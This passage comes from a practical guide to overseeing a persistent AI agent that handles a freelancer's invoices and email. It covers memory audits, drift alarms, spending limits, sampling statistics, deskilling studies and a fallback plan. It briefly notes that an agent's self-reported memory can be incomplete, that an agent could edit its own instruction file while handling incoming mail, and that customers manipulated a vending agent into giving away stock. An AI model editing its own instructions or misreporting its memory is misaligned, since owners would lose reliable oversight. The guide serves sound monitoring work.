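| Accountant: Dana Ortiz | The freelancer changed accountants in September | Accountant since 1 September: Lee Park. Replaces Dana Ortiz. Source: owner, 30 November |
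| Northside's invoices are duplicates | The agent guessed this from one payment reminder | Northside sends reminders. Compare invoice numbers before skipping anything. Source: owner, 30 November |
| Prefers very short replies | The freelancer was talking about sales offers | Keep replies to sales offers short. Doesn't apply to clients. Source: owner, 4 March |
| May send replies to Birch & Co. | The freelancer approved one reply in May | Deleted |
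| Pay Oakfield's invoices quickly | Oakfield asked for this, not the freelancer | Oakfield asked for quick payment. Not an instruction. Source: Oakfield's email, 9 October |
| Three client projects are open | This was true in August | Count the open projects in the project folder each time. Source: owner, 30 November |
| Never archive a client's question | This is a standing rule | Moved to the instruction file |

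Checking 40 entries at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes, or $20 of the freelancer's time. The first inspection will take longer because few entries will have a source. But if the false note about Northside made the agent skip even one invoice, the loss would be ten times that $20, by the earlier estimate.

Liu and colleagues suggest also recording which model wrote each line and with what confidence, since a stronger model may later rely on a weaker one's guess. They would rank lines the owner wrote above lines a model wrote. nanoMuse doesn't yet record sources this way, so its owners would have to add this information by hand.

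A fact that the freelancer deletes from MEMORY.md may still be in the daily notes, where a search can find it. OpenClaw has a command that removes the memories it can trace to a particular conversation. The command deletes immediately unless it is run with the preview option, which OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains. The command doesn't remove the original transcripts, external backups or any paraphrases it can't trace, but it removes an entry completely even if other conversations also supported it.

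Owners can also set the background job that updates the memory to skip sessions triggered by incoming Gmail messages. But the agent could still edit the memory files and the instruction file during those sessions unless its permissions prevent it, so the freelancer should compare the instruction file with a saved copy too.

The three kinds of question in Chao and colleagues' test make a good check of a changed fact. After replacing the accountant, the freelancer could ask these in separate new sessions:

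- "Is Dana Ortiz still my accountant?"
- "Draft an email to my accountant, Dana Ortiz, about October's receipts."
- "Draft an email to my accountant about October's receipts."

In the second case, the agent should point out that the accountant has changed. In the third, it should address the draft to Lee Park without a reminder. An agent that answers the first question correctly may still fail the others, because finding the new fact is easier than acting on it.

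Compaction needs a separate test. In OpenClaw, the owner can start it by typing "/compact", and the summary is saved in the session's transcript. The freelancer can give the agent a few rules in a harmless test chat, compact the chat and check which rules are still in the summary. Any rule that matters should be in the instruction file regardless of the result.

### Memory the owner can't read

Some memory isn't available as text. Under a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that display them, an agent should omit its compaction summary if it has no unencrypted version that users can see. The lists of numbers used for searching aren't readable either, though the software usually stores the original text with them. Feng and colleagues found that some open-source agents keep records about the user, and that their code doesn't make clear whether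 the user can ever see them.

Muse falls somewhere in between. According to Liu and colleagues, people can open and edit its memory files, and the agent has a tool that shows where a memory came from and what it replaced. The system also has a larger bank of memories with its own index, kept up to date by background jobs that the agent can't schedule.

When there are no files to read, an owner can ask the agent to list what it remembers. The list is the agent's own account, so it may leave out entries or include things the agent inferred on the spot. Asking about facts that have changed is more reliable, because the owner knows the right answer. But this only tests facts the owner thinks to ask about, so it can't reveal an unexpected note about Northside's invoices.

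Running the same task with and without memory can expose some unexpected notes. The freelancer could give the agent copies of 20 old messages, several times with memory on and several times with it off. If the agent skips Northside's invoice only when memory is on, a saved note is probably responsible. This works only if the product lets the owner turn memory off, and only for notes that affect how the agent handles the chosen messages.

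The remaining option is to reset the memory and start again from a short file the freelancer wrote. The agent loses some useful notes, but the freelancer knows what it starts with. A reset may not erase everything, since Leon, another assistant Feng and colleagues examined, keeps deleted records for a time before removing them permanently. If a product offers neither a readable export nor a reset, the freelancer shouldn't use it for work where a wrong note could be expensive, because they couldn't reliably find or remove the note.

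## Keeping a long-running automation correct, and being able to do without it

An agent with an accurate memory and unchanged instructions can still start making mistakes, because it depends on things its owner doesn't control. Suppose the freelancer's agent passed every test in March. By June its mail login may have expired, a supplier may have changed its file format, or a new client may be sending invoices in a language the tests didn't cover. The company behind the agent may also have replaced the model.

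An expired login usually stops all the work at once, and a new invoice layout from one supplier affects that supplier's invoices. A change to the model or the software around it can make many kinds of work slightly worse, and this kind of problem is the hardest of the three to notice.

### Changes the owner didn't make

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

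| Introduced | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A faulty update that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | The agent seemed forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write shorter messages | Scores fell by 3% on one test of coding quality | 20 April |

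The changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not programs that called the same models directly. Watching for a new model name wouldn't have revealed the first two changes, because the names stayed the same.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The faulty update had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. An owner with one inbox has far less data than Anthropic and would probably have attributed a few extra mistakes to chance.

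Drift can also come from the agent's own history. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away stock, until the business went broke.

When a company retires a service, the failure is more obvious. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, a service for building bots, on 26 August 2026, a year after announcing the date. In the forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), one owner reports that they lost their help bot in the shutdown. A former colleague had typed the bot's instructions into OpenAI's website years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy. Another contributor, who knew about the retirement but hadn't realised that they used the service, found what they needed in old logs.

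On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. The recommended replacement may not last long. When OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, it suggested gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which it removed in July. Each switch can change how an automation behaves.

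### An alarm for missing messages

People also pay less attention after months without trouble. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. In the 37 minutes it was on before a fatal crash, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds. An owner's checks should therefore run on a schedule, and automatically where possible.

The first is an alarm that goes off when an expected message doesn't arrive. Programmers use monitoring services that provide a private web address, which the automation contacts at the end of each successful run. If the freelancer's agent hasn't done so by nine on a working day, the service sends a text message. The alarm has to run on a different computer from the agent, or it will be off whenever the agent's computer is.

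This would have caught Wu's job that nobody had scheduled, if Wu had set up the alarm when writing the job. It could also have exposed the 60 days of failed backups, if each backup sent the signal only after it completed.

An agent with an expired mail login might still finish its run and send the signal. To prevent this, the freelancer can schedule an email to their own inbox at 7:55 each morning with a new code word. Ordinary code sends the signal only if the agent has returned that day's word. The signal then shows that the agent reached new mail, though it may have missed other messages.

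A freelancer who doesn't want another service can have the agent send a report every day, even when there is no mail, and set themselves a reminder to look for it. This is less reliable because they may ignore the reminder. Either way, it's worth pausing the agent one morning to see whether its absence gets noticed.

### A count with a normal range

The next check is whether the amount of work looks normal. The freelancer receives an average of three invoices a day. If they arrive independently, about 5% of days (*e*⁻³) will have none, so roughly one empty day a month is normal. Two empty days in a row should happen only about once in 400 pairs of days.

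Weekly counts are more useful. With an average of 15 invoices a week, the count should be between 8 and 23 in about 96% of weeks. If the agent started missing half the invoices, the count would fall below 8 in about 52% of weeks, so the freelancer would probably notice within two weeks.

If the automation missed one invoice in ten, its weekly invoice count would fall below 8 only 4% of the time, compared with 2% when nothing is wrong, so the count can reveal a large failure but not a small one.

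Invoices often arrive in batches, for instance at the end of a month, so the freelancer should base the normal range on their own records. The counts should come from the spreadsheet and the mail program, not the agent's report. The freelancer should also pause the agent and look at the archive if a count is unusually high, for example if the agent archives 200 messages on a day when it would usually archive 42.

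### Limits that end loops

Mittal and colleagues found that continuing to run without making progress is one of the failures users experience most often, and the least researched. Owners therefore have little tested advice on setting limits, but they can base their first limits on what a normal run uses.

Suppose the freelancer's agent usually runs for ten minutes a day and uses 40 cents' worth of the model. Daily limits of 30 minutes and $1.20 would leave room for busy days and cap spending at $24 over 20 working days, compared with the usual $8. The software or the model provider has to enforce these limits, not the agent.

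If the agent runs often, the freelancer needs a daily spending limit as well as a limit on each run. At OpenClaw's default of up to 48 checks a day, a $1.20 limit per run would still allow $57.60 a day. When a run reaches its limit, the software should mark it as unfinished and alert the freelancer. If the software just restarts the run, the agent may get stuck in the same place.

Rising costs can also be an early sign of a fault. Anthropic believes the faulty update in March also caused some users to reach their usage limits faster than expected.

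### Rerunning the test set

The freelancer should rerun the saved test set after every change they know about, and also once a month, because a provider may make a change without announcing it.

A small decline may not show up in the total score. Suppose a change raises the agent's error rate from 2% to 5%. In a test of 60 invoices, the chance of three or more errors rises from 12% to 58%. Three errors are a reason to investigate, but if the freelancer investigates only at that point, they would miss the decline 42% of the time.

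Comparing the results invoice by invoice gives more information than comparing totals. If the agent read an invoice correctly in all five runs in May but in only two of five in June, something has probably changed, even if the total is similar.

The freelancer should keep the test set in their own files. OpenAI offered a platform for storing and running such tests, but made existing tests read-only on 31 October 2026 and planned to close the platform on 30 November.

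### What a monthly sample can detect

Old tests can't show how the agent handles new kinds of input, so the freelancer also needs to check some of its recent work. If a fault affects a share *p* of items, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains at least one affected item is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

This gives the following figures:

| Items affected by the fault | Sample of 20 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 | 20 a month for a year |
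|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 87% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 91% |

A sample of 20 is likely to include a fault that affects 10% of items but will usually miss one that affects 1%. The last column shows that repeating small samples over a year raises the chance of including a fault, though a year is a long time to leave an expensive one in place. The freelancer also has to recognise the fault. If they spot nine in ten affected items, the chance of catching the 10% fault with one sample falls from 88% to 85%.

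The freelancer already checks every invoice, so the sample is most useful for the 840 archived messages. Reading 20 of them takes about five minutes. If 2% of messages have always been misfiled, a sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one mistake even though nothing has changed, so a single mistake is a reason to read another 20.

Two or more mistakes in the first 20 are stronger evidence. The chance of that is about 6% if the error rate is still 2%, but 61% if it has risen to 10%. The freelancer should then look for a cause, starting with what the wrongly archived messages have in common.

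The sample has to be random, because the 20 most recent messages might all come from the same quiet afternoon. The freelancer can number the messages in a spreadsheet and have it pick 20 at random. They should also read every archived message from new senders, since a random sample may not include any.

### Whether the owner's skills fade

To check an agent's work, an owner has to know what good work looks like. People may lose that knowledge, or never acquire it, if they stop doing the task themselves.

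Researchers have mostly studied learners. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a school experiment in which nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics. Compared with the control group, students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got 48% better grades during practice but 17% worse results in an exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor designed to guide students through problems largely avoided this harm.

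*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for 11 or 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also used fraction problems, but its assistant gave complete answers only when participants asked for them.

The evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where software can point out possible polyps during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, which compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after their clinics introduced it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and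 after their use of such software.

The table compares unaided results. In the first three rows, *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of their scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Unaided task | After using AI | No earlier AI use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers' quiz on a new programming library | about 50% | 67% | *d* = 0.74 |
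| Fractions, Liu and colleagues' first experiment | 57% | 74% | *d* = 0.45 |
| Fractions, Liu and colleagues' second experiment | 71% | 77% | *d* = 0.20 |
| Fractions, Maier and colleagues | 62% | 65% | Could be chance |
| Examinations that found a precancerous growth, Poland | 22.4% | 28.4% | 6 percentage points |
| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, experienced doctors, Norway | 27.2% | 28.3% | Could be chance |
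| The same, inexperienced doctors, Norway | 36.3% | 31.9% | Could be chance |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment may exaggerate the loss, because its rules excluded more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group. The second experiment corrected this, and the effect was less than half as large.

The loss seems to depend on how much of the thinking people hand over. In the second experiment, participants who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without help, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance was more closely related to how much people reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

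In a larger experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem, some of them with GPT-4.1. On questions they answered without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used it did no worse than the others, and less educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations. Among participants who relied heavily on the AI, those who spent longer on the task scored 0.732 on the researchers' scale, and those who spent less time scored 0.065.

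The Polish result is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports objections that the before and after patient groups differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of performance didn't fall significantly. The Norwegian trial is more reassuring, but its doctors still did every examination themselves while using the software. The freelancer's agent enters the invoices alone, so the freelancer gets no practice at entering them but still looks at each one during the daily check.

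The freelancer will still know how to type an amount into a spreadsheet, but is more likely to forget which supplier splits its bills, where to download an invoice that never comes by email, or what a normal month looks like. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that none of these studies tested whether people become worse at checking work after months of delegating it.

Owners also can't rely on how capable they feel. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI help and then without it. In the unaided rounds, they did not reliably do better than people who had never had help, but they rated their own success higher. The freelancer has to try the work without the automation to find out whether they can still do it.

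### Depending on a provider

An automation can also become unaffordable. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans to power outside agents such as OpenClaw. It had announced the change late the day before, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Subscribers could still use Claude with those agents, but had to pay by usage. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that thousands of users faced increases of up to 50 times their previous monthly cost.

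The terms kept changing. In May, Anthropic said subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)). In June, it announced that the new system was in force, then suspended it two hours later (凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026)). Claude Help Center's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* suggests that credits have since returned for at least two plans.

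Anthropic had a plausible reason for the April change. A person may send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests, so a flat price that covers a person's use may not cover an agent's. Any provider that sells flat-rate plans could face the same problem.

A provider or government can also withdraw access to a model. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reports that US export controls cut off users in other countries from Claude Fable 5 days after its release in June 2026. The model returned about a week before 8 July, when Anthropic removed it from regular subscriptions and limited it to people who paid by use. A freelancer outside the United States who had built an automation around it would have lost it twice in about a month.

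Owners may find it hardest to leave a provider that holds their agent's memory. If the freelancer can't export that memory, they will have to teach a new agent about every client again. Even an export may contain notes that only make sense with the old agent's tools. To test the export, the freelancer can remove anything confidential from a copy, give it to another agent, and ask a few questions with known answers.

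### The fallback plan

A fallback plan lets the freelancer keep working if the agent fails, becomes too expensive or disappears. It should fit on a page or two:

| Part of the plan | What the freelancer prepares |
|---|---|
| Manual instructions | Where each supplier's invoices arrive, what goes in each column, and when payments are due |
| Practice | One month's invoices entered by hand each year |
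| Data | A monthly copy of the spreadsheet as a CSV file, which most spreadsheet programs can open, with the invoices as PDFs |
| The agent's setup | Text copies of its instructions, memory and permissions, with the test set |
| Someone to switch it off | A named person with written steps, who has tried them once |
| Decision date | A day every six months for deciding whether to keep the agent |

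The manual instructions should explain how to do the job without the agent. A step such as "Check the agent's list of suppliers" is useless once the agent is no longer available. To test the instructions, a friend who has never done the freelancer's books can try to enter five invoices using only what is written. Every question the friend asks will show what is missing.

Entering a month's invoices by hand takes three hours, two more than checking the agent's rows, so it costs an extra $120. The freelancer should do it before looking at the agent's work for that month, so that comparing the two sets checks both the agent's work and the freelancer's own ability. Nobody has tested how often a person needs this kind of practice, so once a year is a guess. Anyone who struggles with it should do it more often.

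A persistent agent also keeps working when its owner can't. If the freelancer is in hospital for three weeks, it may go on archiving clients' messages with nobody checking. The person named to step in, such as a partner or an accountant, needs to know how to pause the agent, disconnect it from the freelancer's accounts and find the manual instructions. Giving that person emergency access, if the mail service offers it, is safer than sharing a password. If the product allows it, the freelancer can also set the agent's schedule to end after a month unless renewed.

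On the decision date, the freelancer compares what the agent saves with what it costs. By the earlier estimates, it saves $93 a month on invoices and $126 on archiving, or $219 in total. If checking archived mail, inspecting the agent's memory and watching for faults take an hour and a half a month, which costs $90, that leaves $129 to pay for the agent. A $20 subscription would be worthwhile, but not if its price rose 50-fold to $1,000.

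Before that day, the freelancer should write down what would make them stop using the agent. The list might include costs above $129, two bad samples in a row, or a month of doing the work by hand that went badly. If the freelancer hasn't decided by that date, the agent's schedule should end and its access should expire.
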